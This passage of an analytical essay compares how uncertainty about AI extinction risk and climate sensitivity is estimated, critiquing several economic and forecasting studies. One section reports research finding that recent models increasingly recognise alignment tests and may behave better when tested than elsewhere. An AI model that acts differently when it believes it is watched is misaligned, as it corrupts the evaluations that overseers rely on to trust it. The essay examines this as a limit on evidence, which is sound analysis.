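By this test, AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids. That would be a reason to worry about the dismal theorem if the harm were a quantity with no upper limit, but extinction is a yes-or-no event.

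### One probability and one loss

With only two outcomes, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of extinction and *L* is how bad it would be. People may be very unsure about *p*, but only its average matters for a single event. If *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the chance of extinction is 1%, and a bet on it should have the same odds as if *p* were known to be 1%. Since *p* can't exceed 100%, uncertainty about it can't make the expected loss infinite.

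The mean can still be far from the median. Suppose someone thinks that *p* lies between 0.01% and 10%, and gives each factor of ten within that range the same chance (a log-uniform distribution). The median is then 0.32%, but the mean is 1.4%. The table shows the effect of changing the range.

| Range for *p* | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 10% | 0.32% | 1.4% |
| 0.0001% to 10% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
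| 0.01% to 100% | 1% | 11% |

Lowering the bottom of the range a hundredfold cuts the median by 90% but the mean by only 40%. Raising the top tenfold multiplies the mean by more than seven. In the first row, values above 1% have a third of the probability but account for 90% of the mean. An arbitrary choice about the extreme end therefore still matters, as it did for Weitzman, but its effect is bounded.

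*L* has no such limit. Growiec and Prettner point out that if future welfare counts as much as present welfare, a future in which humans never go extinct has infinite value, and any future that ends is worth less. The expected loss can therefore still be infinite, even though the probability has no fat tail. Economists usually avoid this by discounting the future or counting only people alive now.

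### Why the median misleads

Many estimates of *p* come from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Bates wrote for a contest in 2022, argues that people who do this overestimate the danger. Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The respondents gave probabilities for six steps in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of how the invention of highly capable AI could lead to a system out of human control permanently disempowering humanity. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%.

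Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The headline estimate of 1.6% is a geometric mean, which, like the median, gives much less weight to the high results than an ordinary average does.

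Bates is right that the distribution is lopsided. A single answer of 1% pulls the whole product below 1%, and no answer to another step can bring it back up. But this doesn't reduce the chance of catastrophe. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so random sampling cannot lower the mean. The ordinary average of the 5,000 results is about 9.7%. (The 18.7% is higher because Bates averaged the answers to each step by their odds, which gives more weight to answers close to 100%.)

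The ordinary average of the probabilities is the right one to use for a decision. Suppose a warehouse holds two equal batches of parachutes, one in which 1% fail and another in which 49% fail. If 1,000 people each jump with a parachute chosen at random, the average risk is 25% and about 250 of them will die. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of only 9%, so a manager who used it would badly underestimate the deaths, at about 90.

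The geometric mean is better justified when several people forecast the same event, because forecasters have had good results from combining answers this way. But most of the 5,000 products combine one person's answer to the first step with other people's answers to the rest, so they are not any one person's forecast. When Bates asked the respondents directly for the overall risk, their answers averaged 23.2%.

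Mixing the answers also removes any correlation between them. Suppose two steps each have either a 10% or a 90% chance, with both values equally likely. If the steps are independent, the average chance of both happening is 25%. If the same unknown fact makes both likely or both unlikely, the average is 41%. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. The model also assumes that only one dangerous system is ever built, so it leaves out the possibility that people contain the first but not the second.

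Bates's practical advice holds up better than the headline figure. If some of the uncertainty about *p* can be resolved, finding out whether the risk is high or low may be very valuable. For the first row of the table above, suppose that a precaution would remove the risk entirely but is worth its price only if *p* is above 2%. Someone who has to decide now should not buy it, because the mean is 1.4%. Someone who could learn *p* first would buy it in 23% of cases. Neither decision depends on the median. Learning *p* first would reduce the average combined loss from the precaution and the remaining risk from the equivalent of a 1.4% chance of extinction to the equivalent of a 0.75% chance.

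### A danger that returns every year

The average probability is no longer enough when the same danger recurs. If the chance of extinction is known to be 1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Suppose instead that the yearly chance is constant but unknown, equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. It still averages 1%, but the chance of extinction within a century is 47%.

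| Chance of extinction within | 1 year | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known yearly chance of 1% | 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| Equal odds of 0.1% and 1.9% | 1% | 47% | 82% |

Once the high hazard has made extinction nearly certain, it can add little to the risk, whereas the low hazard leaves a good chance of survival for centuries. Survival is also evidence that the hazard is low. People still alive after 100 years could conclude with 86% probability that the low hazard was the true one, and their estimate of the risk in the following year would fall from 1% to about 0.35%.

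This can be a reason to spend more on safety. With a known hazard of 1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 100 years. With the uncertain hazard, the expected lifespan is the average of about 1,000 years and 53 years, or about 526 years. Surviving the coming year therefore gains humanity about five times as many expected years when the hazard is uncertain.

How much of this applies to AI depends on whether the hazard is roughly constant over time. If most of the danger comes from a few transitions, such as the first systems that can overpower people, a decade without a catastrophe before them is little evidence about that danger. The rule for single events would then be more accurate.

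### Putting a price on the risk

Economists who estimate how much to spend on AI safety mostly treat extinction as a single event. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does so in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), which compares the risk from AI with the pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP to reduced economic activity during Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones suggests that the risk from AI over the next decade may be at least as large, although he concedes that 4% was not necessarily the right amount to spend on the pandemic.

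His basic calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger arrives within 20 years, people could justify paying up to about 6% of GDP a year to remove it completely. The calculation counts only people who are already alive.

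Money would probably not remove the risk completely, so Jones's model also specifies what spending achieves. If *X* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

$$\delta(X) = \delta_0\left[1 - \varphi + \varphi(1-\xi)^X\right]$$

where *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of the removable part that one year of GDP would eliminate. Jones chose a baseline value for each parameter, then ran 10 million simulations that drew values at random from a range.

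| Parameter | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (*δ*₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that money can remove (*φ*) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Effect of one year of GDP (*ξ*) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In Jones's baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Halving the risk lowers this to 8.3%, and doubling the risk raises it to 23.2%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure is 5.9%. If people also care about one future generation the size of today's population, it is 29.5%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations but was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

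These figures appear too high. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 for someone who consumes $56,000 a year, the US average. In Jones's baseline, this lowers their risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The cause seems to be that the model measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which makes the value of life ten times too high relative to spending.

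When both are measured in years, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The averages from the simulations must be too high for the same reason. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. For those risks, the corrected model recommends spending about 8% and 15.8% of GDP a year, respectively.

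The result also depends heavily on *ξ*, which nobody has measured. In the baseline, the first $1 billion of US spending would lower the probability of extinction by about one in 8 million. With 340 million Americans and each life valued at $10 million, the reduction would have to be one in 3.4 million for the spending to break even. A few well-chosen projects could easily do better than break even, even if spending a tenth of GDP would be wasteful. As Jones notes, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on preventing catastrophes without giving any weight to future generations.

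However, the value of a statistical life may be a poor guide to valuing extinction risk. It is estimated from small risks that people face separately, where the rest of the population survives. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept more risk of their own death than humanity should accept of its extinction, because a population can replace individuals who die but can't recover from extinction. Jones's values would then be too low, by an amount that can't be estimated from market data.

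### What people would give up by avoiding AI

So far the calculation has treated AI only as a danger. If AI could also make people much richer or healthier, delaying or forgoing it would mean delaying or losing those benefits. Growiec and Prettner compare a world without an AI takeover, in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one in which AI runs the economy and consumption grows by 5% to 40% a year. In the second world, the AI may be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human welfare, in which case everyone dies immediately. They ask how high the probability of misalignment could be before a planner who cares about human welfare would prefer to do without the AI.

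The risk the planner would accept depends most on relative risk aversion, *η*. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a risk of up to 45% if *η* is 1, 0.28% if *η* is 1.5, and about 0.001% if *η* is 2. When *η* is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so people who already live well have little to gain from becoming vastly richer.

The opposite happens when *η* is below 1. With *η* = 0.7, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 1%, the value of the AI economy is infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. This result is the dismal theorem in reverse, with an unlimited benefit in place of an unlimited loss, and it is no more convincing as a guide to policy.

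The tiny limits for higher values of *η* come partly from how Growiec and Prettner set their scale. They make life worth nothing at a consumption of 1, which they describe as a subsistence level, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 on that scale. Someone who lives on $47,000 a year would therefore still find life worth living on $2 a year. With *η* = 2, one year of life is worth 47,000 years of consumption. Jones values about 40 remaining years of life at $10 million, which makes one year worth about 4.5 years of consumption.

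The next table repeats their calculation with Jones's value. The last column uses growth of 10%.

| *η* | Value of a year of life in their model, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk in their model | With a value of 4.5 | With a value of 4.5 and 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 65% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 20% | 14% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 10% | 8% |

Risk aversion still matters, but at 30% growth the limits now differ by a factor of about six instead of about 40,000. Under these assumptions, even quite cautious people would accept a substantial risk for AI that delivered such growth. They would still want to reduce the risk if they could do so without giving up much.

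Jones had studied the same trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. He also found that how much risk is acceptable depends on risk aversion. When *η* is above 1, extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer, while life becomes more valuable to them, so they should take fewer risks for growth.

Jones's more surprising finding, as he later summarized it, was that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. For example, if AI doubled a person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, they could accept a 50% risk of immediate death and still expect to live 40 years. If they discounted future years of life at 3% a year, the highest risk they could accept would be 23%. Risk aversion about consumption makes no difference here, because the gain and the loss are both years of life. But this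 calculation covers only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might come later, and they would gain much less from earlier medical progress.

The choice between building AI now and never building it also leaves out the option of building it later. With growth of 30%, a discount rate of 3% and a year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption, a one-year delay reduces welfare by about as much as an extra 0.5 percentage points of extinction risk if *η* is 2, or 1.9 points if *η* is 1. Delay is worthwhile if people use the time to reduce the risk by more than that. If they learn nothing during the delay, they lose a year of benefits and face the same risk.

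Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would pay to make AI safe if its development could not be stopped. With *η* = 1, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, people would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At first, this would leave them with an eighth of today's consumption. But an economy that grows by 30% a year grows eightfold in about seven years, so they would reach each later level of consumption about seven years late.

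They also consider a 1% chance of extinction at the takeover and a further 1% chance 50 years later. Avoiding both would be worth between 12% and 98% of consumption, depending on growth and the discount rate. They link these chances to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the overall risk below 0.01%. But the 1% figures assume a takeover, which has only a 0.5% chance in their illustration of his view, so people who shared that view would pay far less today.

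### Harm that accumulates

Extinction at a single moment is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up until society can't recover. Growiec and Prettner use her terms, and their examples of accumulative risks include growing pollution, the loss of social ties, and people losing their sense of purpose in an automated world.

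They model accumulation as a yearly chance of extinction that rises as the economy grows. In one version, the chance is *ε* times the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate *g*, humanity's expected lifespan is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\varepsilon g}}$$

With *ε* = 0.0001, this is about 560 years at 5% growth and 229 years at 30%. Faster growth therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, and a planner with *η* = 1.5 would reject the AI economy unless *ε* were almost exactly zero. In another version, the yearly chance levels off. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the same planner would then accept a yearly chance of at most about 0.009%. Both results use the scale that makes life so valuable in the table above, so they probably overstate how cautious people should be.

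Even in these versions, where the danger builds up gradually, the loss is all or nothing. Accumulative harm could also leave people alive but worse off. Growiec and Prettner count both extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom, although people who had lost control of their future might live comfortably or miserably. The respondents in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* did not all agree that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and on average they gave an 87% chance that it would be.

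Once analysts count partial losses, the outcome can again take many values. Suppose that *η* is 2 and a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. Permanently losing half of one's consumption is then 22% as bad as death, and losing 80% is 89% as bad. Losing 82% is about as bad as death, and larger losses are worse. Extinction therefore no longer sets an upper limit on the loss, unless analysts assume that no life can be worse than death. Weitzman's floor under consumption is in effect that assumption. Without it, analysts must again decide where to cap the losses they count.

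Deaths cannot exceed the world population, but the shape of the tail still matters. Suppose that AI disasters kill between 1,000 and 8 billion people, with sizes that follow a power law cut off at the upper limit. If the chance of exceeding *x* deaths falls roughly as $x^{-0.5}$, events that kill more than a billion people account for about 65% of expected deaths. If it falls as $x^{-1.5}$, they account for less than 0.1%. In the first case, preventing the very worst disasters should come before almost everything else, while in the second, most of the benefit would come from preventing smaller ones.

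## Whether evidence can shrink the tail

In Weitzman's model, how much people would give up now to protect against an uncertain future depends on how many independent observations they have. Climate scientists have been collecting evidence about climate sensitivity for more than 45 years. Their range of estimates barely changed for most of that time, and in 2007 two researchers gave a mathematical reason to expect little further progress, but the range has since narrowed by about half.

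### Why climate sensitivity has a long upper tail

The formula for climate sensitivity is the sum of a series. Besides melting ice, warming puts more water vapour into the air, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and it alters clouds. If these feedbacks add *g* degrees for every degree of warming, the first 1.2°C from a doubling of carbon dioxide leads to another 1.2*g*, which leads to another 1.2*g*², and so on. As long as *g* is below 1, the total is

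$$S = 1.2\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots) = \frac{1.2}{1-g}$$

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this formula to explain the shape of published estimates. Studies of climate models typically put *g* at about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13. A *g* of 0.65 gives a sensitivity of 3.4°C, while a value 0.13 lower gives 2.5°C and a value 0.13 higher gives 5.5°C. Raising *g* by 0.13 therefore changes sensitivity about twice as much as lowering it by the same amount.

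The individual feedbacks add up to *g*. In one set of models, water vapour and related changes contributed 0.31, clouds 0.22 and melting ice 0.09. Water vapour had the largest effect, but the cloud contribution varied far more between models and accounted for nearly 90% of the variance in the total.

If *f* is the probability density of *g*, the density of climate sensitivity is

$$h(S) = \frac{1.2}{S^2}\, f\!\left(1 - \frac{1.2}{S}\right)$$

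With a normal curve for *f*, this closely matched most of the published distributions that Roe and Baker tried, including one based on about 5,700 runs of a climate model. They concluded that the long tail appears whenever the feedbacks are strongly positive and somewhat uncertain, even without chaos or an undiscovered process.

### What better knowledge of feedbacks would do

Roe and Baker then argued that learning more about the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range for sensitivity. They looked at the chance that sensitivity lies between 4.5°C, the top of the IPCC's range at the time, and 8°C. The table shows this chance, calculated from their formula with *g* centred on 0.65. The last column includes any *g* of 1 or more, for which the formula has no finite answer.

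| Standard deviation of *g* | Middle 68% of the range for *S* | Chance of 4.5 to 8°C | Chance of more than 8°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.2 to 8.0°C | 18% | 16% |
| 0.13 | 2.5 to 5.5°C | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 2.7 to 4.8°C | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 3.0 to 4.0°C | 5% | 0.003% |

Halving the uncertainty from 0.20 to 0.10 leaves the third column unchanged, as Roe and Baker said, but shrinks the range in the second column by almost two thirds. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, called the third column's insensitivity a mathematical artefact. The chance of landing in a fixed interval above the centre is small when a distribution is very narrow, because nearly all of it lies below the interval, and small when it is very wide, because much of it lies on either side. The chance peaks between these extremes and changes little near the peak.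 They found that, by ordinary measures of spread, uncertainty about sensitivity shrinks at least in proportion to uncertainty about the feedbacks.

Hannart and colleagues were right about the width of the range, but the last column matters most for catastrophic risk. The figure there falls even faster, by a factor of seven when the uncertainty halves. Roe and Baker had noticed that the chance of more than 8°C declines steadily, but they gave this little weight in their conclusion.

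Evidence can lower the far tail, but it can't change how quickly the tail falls as sensitivity rises. For very high sensitivities, *h*(*S*) falls as 1/*S*² whatever the standard deviation of *g*, so long as *g* has some chance of reaching 1. Millner used this exponent of 2 when he extended the dismal theorem. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.05 makes the far tail about 450 million times lower. Someone who accepts an unlimited loss will still get an infinite answer from the remaining tail, but enough evidence can reassure anyone who accepts a limit on the loss, however high.

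### The range that finally narrowed

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed a handful of early climate models for the US National Academy of Sciences. The panel estimated climate sensitivity at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

| Assessment | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| First three IPCC reports, 1990 to 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 3.0°C |
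| Fourth IPCC report, 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| Fifth IPCC report, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 1.3°C |
| Sixth IPCC report, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C | 1.5°C |

Roe and Baker correctly predicted that the range would stay much the same in the first report after 2007. The same prediction would have been wrong for the following report, which narrowed the range.

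The range narrowed because Steven Sherwood and colleagues, and then the IPCC, systematically combined separate kinds of evidence, not because climate models improved. *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* (2024) points out that the newest generation of models disagreed more than the one before, with some projecting faster warming than any earlier model.

The physics of individual processes is one kind. Researchers estimate each feedback from satellite data, theory and detailed simulations of clouds, then add them up. The thermometer record is another. If the planet has warmed by Δ*T* in response to a forcing *F*, which is the net energy that human activity has added per square metre, and is still absorbing *N*, then

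$$S = \frac{F_{2\times}\,\Delta T}{F - N}$$

where *F*₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre. The difficulty is *F*. Air pollution includes aerosols, small particles that reflect sunlight, and nobody knows exactly how much warming they have hidden. With 1°C of warming and an *N* of 0.6, a forcing of 2.6 gives a sensitivity of 2.0°C, a forcing of 1.9 gives 3.1°C, and a forcing of 1.2 gives 6.7°C. The uncertain quantity is in the denominator again, so the thermometer record is much better at ruling out low sensitivities than high ones.

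Past climates provide evidence against a very high climate sensitivity, which would have made the last ice age much colder than the geological evidence indicates. In *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2013) used the ice age cycles to estimate a sensitivity of 3°C, plus or minus 1°C. Ice sheets cooled some regions much more than others, which complicates estimates of this kind. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) found that accounting for this uneven cooling lowers the estimated sensitivity.

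Combining the evidence works because the errors have different sources. Suppose three findings would each be four times less likely if sensitivity were 6°C than if it were 3°C. Together they favour 3°C by 64 to 1 if their errors are independent, but by little more than 4 to 1 if a single mistake could explain all three. Analysts therefore have to work out which errors the findings share. Cooke and Wielicki warn in *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity* (2018) that common rules of thumb for combining evidence easily mislead people.

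The upper tail shrank along with the rest. The 22 studies that Weitzman averaged gave a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C. The Sixth Assessment's 90% range is 2 to 5°C. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2023) used this range to calibrate a climate model. If Weitzman's extra feedback is added to the 5°C upper limit, the warming with a 5% chance of being exceeded is about 7°C, down from his 10°C.

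The progress looks modest when measured in feedbacks. The Sixth Assessment's likely range corresponds to a *g* between 0.52 and 0.70, or a standard deviation of just under 0.1 around a centre of 0.61, compared with Roe and Baker's 0.13 around 0.65. If the errors follow a normal curve, that small change reduces the chance of a sensitivity above 8°C from about 6% to less than 1%. The steepness of the formula makes the tail long, but it also means that learning a little more about feedbacks removes much of the tail.

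### Recent evidence for and against high sensitivity

Most new estimates of climate sensitivity remain close to 3°C. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used satellites to measure how much of the water in clouds is ice. Clouds with more liquid and less ice reflect more sunlight, so clouds that turn from ice to liquid as the planet warms will slow the warming. Climate models started with too little ice, so they underestimated this effect. Correcting the error lowered the total cloud feedback from 0.54 to 0.30 watts per square metre per degree.

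That correction alone would reduce a sensitivity of 3.2°C to about 2.7°C. When Zhou and colleagues combined it with the other evidence, their median fell only to 3.0°C, and the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded fell from 4.7 to 4.5°C. The result depends on a relationship across only eight models, though it held when they left out each model in turn. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026) also estimates a sensitivity near 3°C, by calculating the feedbacks from the climate's average state instead of from simulated warming.

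Other estimates are higher. In papers from 2023 and 2025, James Hansen raised his estimate substantially, to more than 4°C, partly because he thinks aerosols have hidden more warming than the IPCC assumes. *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025) gives a range of 2 to 7°C. It relies on modern measurements of the planet's heat, which are weak at ruling out high values, so its high upper end is unsurprising and is not much evidence against a range that also draws on past climates.

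A more serious doubt is that sensitivity may change as carbon dioxide rises. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues found that in 13 of 14 climate models, each further doubling causes more warming than the last. *High-resolution simulations reveal positive global warming feedback from Pacific low clouds* adds a possible mechanism. In detailed simulations of 4°C of warming, low clouds amplified the warming about three times as strongly when carbon dioxide was also quadrupled. The simulations took their large-scale conditions from one climate model and warmed the whole ocean evenly, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the narrower range applies to a single doubling, and researchers know less about the much higher concentrations at which the worst outcomes would occur.

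Observing more warming may not resolve the uncertainty about climate sensitivity either. In *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025) simulated records of future temperature and ocean heat using a model whose sensitivity they had chosen, then tested how well an observer could recover that value. When the true value was 3°C, records from 2020 to 2050 narrowed the observer's 90% range by 42%. By 2100, the range was about 1.2°C wide for low values but still 2.9°C wide for a true value of about 5°C, in which case the central estimate was also off by 16%.

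This is because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm, and a high sensitivity shows up mostly in that slow warming. People watching the temperature would therefore learn least about sensitivity if it were high, which is when they would most need to know. They would learn more about the warming that matters this century. Bauer and colleagues found that an observer could pin down the faster response to rising carbon dioxide whether it was high or low.

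### When feedbacks change and systems tip

The simple formula assumes that *g* stays the same as the planet warms. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, objected that the stubborn uncertainty Roe and Baker described appears only in essentially linear systems. Adding a term for feedbacks that change with temperature gives

$$\frac{(1-g)\,S}{0.3} + aS^2 = 4$$

which reduces to the original formula when *a* is zero. If *a* is positive, feedbacks weaken with warming and the tail is cut short. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, replied that *a* would have to be nearly ten times as large as models indicate to make much difference. In the twelve simulations they listed, it ranged from about −0.06 to 0.06. Zaliapin and Ghil (2011), in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*,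 answered that reliable prediction needs both linear and nonlinear methods.

Both sides were partly right. An *a* of 0.06 hardly changes moderate sensitivities, but it limits warming to 8.2°C at a *g* of 1, where warming would otherwise be infinite. With an *a* of −0.06, the equation has no solution once *g* passes 0.71. This is a tipping point, beyond which warming would continue until something outside the equation stopped it. Four of the twelve simulations had a negative *a*.

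Roe and Baker saw little support in the literature for tipping points as a practical concern on a global scale. But parts of the climate, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, can tip without the whole planet doing so. Evidence about these parts is harder to use, because their past behaviour may be a poor guide to how they behave beyond their thresholds.

Researchers have looked for a warning in the way a system recovers from small disturbances. A ball in a deep bowl quickly rolls back when someone nudges it. As the bowl gets shallower, the ball returns more slowly and random nudges carry it further. If *r* is the rate of recovery and *σ* is the strength of the random disturbances, the variance of the system's fluctuations is

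$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2r}$$

The variance therefore grows as *r* approaches zero, and successive measurements become more similar. For a common type of tipping point called a fold, *r*² declines in a straight line if conditions change at a steady pace, so a researcher can extend the line to zero to estimate the tipping date.

In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated when the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north toward Europe, would collapse. Continuous direct measurements began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a substitute. They estimated a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095.

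Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that uncertainties in the data are too large to predict such dates. When they applied the method to other temperature records and other indirect measures of the circulation, the predicted collapse dates ranged from 2050 to 8065. Ships took few ocean measurements in the early part of the record, and the way researchers fill the gaps can create a trend in the variance unrelated to the currents.

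The method is also very sensitive to small errors. If *r*² has fallen by 20% in a century, the line reaches zero in another 400 years. If the true fall was 30%, it does so in about 230 years, and if it was 10%, in 900. If the apparent fall is entirely an artifact of the data, the method gives no date. The calculation also assumes that the recent trend will continue and that no large disturbance pushes the system over early. Slowing recovery may still be a useful sign that a system is losing stability, but it is a poor basis for predicting when the system will tip.

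### What could count as independent evidence on AI

Climate researchers could combine their evidence because each kind helped estimate the same quantity. The evidence on AI risk includes historical comparisons, tests of current models and theory, and it is much less clear that these help estimate a single quantity.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected historical comparisons, or reference classes, for the chance that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction. Extinction is narrower than AI catastrophe, which also includes a lasting loss of control. He estimated how often something comparable had happened in each class. The table shows his weighted averages for a 50-year period.

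| Reference class | What he measured | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Share of other species that went extinct | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6 to 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | almost 0 to 59% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
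| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

Depending on how he combined the classes, Freitas-Groff's average estimate of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than thousandfold difference. He also estimated that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources people control now.

Even the figures for a single class can depend heavily on how someone counts. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate for inventions comes from a rule for what to believe after a run of harmless cases. With the starting assumption that Freitas-Groff chose, the chance after *n* harmless inventions is

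$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

His highest figure, 6.3%, corresponds to about seven cases, and his lowest, 0.6%, to about 81. He counted both broad categories of invention and individual inventions, and whether the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb are one case or two is a judgment call. Starting from the equally common assumption that every probability is equally likely would nearly double both figures.

Critics call this kind of dispute, in which each side answers one comparison with another, "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to know which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. People who worry a lot about AI, for example, are probably giving weight to what humans did to other animals. He presents the figures as a starting point for further argument.

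That seems a fair use of reference classes, but they can't narrow the range the way the climate evidence did. The thermometer record and the ice ages each rule out some values of the same physical quantity, so using both leaves a narrower range than using either alone. Extinct mammals and recalled cars are competing answers to what AI resembles. An analyst who is unsure which is right has to average them, and adding another class can widen the range. The average also depends mostly on the classes with the highest estimates. If the five in the table had equal weight, the two lowest would contribute less than 1% of the total.

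Tests of current models are closer to measurement. Developers and outside groups check what a model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. But unlike a thermometer reading, the result may depend on whether the model can tell it is being tested. In November 2026 Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises the findings in its *Notes*.

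A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. If so, a hundred alignment tests could all be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement would be little evidence that the model is aligned. This is less of a problem for capability tests, because a model that completes a hard task has shown that it can. But a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask.

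### A theory of thresholds

Physics gave climate researchers a formula with a parameter they could measure. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to supply something similar for AI. He describes a system with a control parameter *α*, such as the computing power used in training or the strength of attempts to break its safeguards. Below a critical value *α*c, the system stays in a safe state and the loss *Y* is zero. Above it, the system jumps to another state and the loss is large. His theorem states that for large *y*

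$$\Pr(Y > y) = \Pr(\alpha \ge \alpha_c + \eta(y))$$

where *η*(*y*) shrinks to zero as *y* grows. People could then estimate the chance of an extreme loss by estimating the chance of crossing the threshold.

The assumption about *η* implies that the loss is sometimes infinite. As *y* grows, the right-hand side approaches the chance of crossing the threshold at all, which Perrier takes to be greater than zero. The chance of a loss larger than every finite number would then also be greater than zero.

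His worked example uses the fold, the same type of tipping point that the Ditlevsens assumed for the Atlantic. The new state starts at zero when *α* reaches the threshold and grows with the square root of the distance beyond it. If the loss is the square of the state, one of the options he gives, it is proportional to how far *α* has gone past the threshold. A huge loss therefore requires a huge overshoot, and *η*(*y*) grows instead of shrinking.

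The tail of the loss then has the same form as the tail of *α*. Large losses are extremely rare if *α* follows a normal curve, but losses follow a power law if *α* does. Perrier's heavy tail comes from the distribution chosen for *α*, not from the fold itself. The climate formula, by contrast, turns thin-tailed uncertainty about *g* into a fat tail for *S*, because *S* grows without limit as *g* approaches 1.

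Perrier uses no data on AI systems, and he acknowledges that little data on AI risk exists and that the meaning of *α* is debatable. Even so, he reasonably suggests that if researchers found a parameter that marks the approach to a dangerous change, developers should monitor it and keep well away from the threshold. Nobody has yet found such a parameter or shown that the danger from AI has such a threshold.

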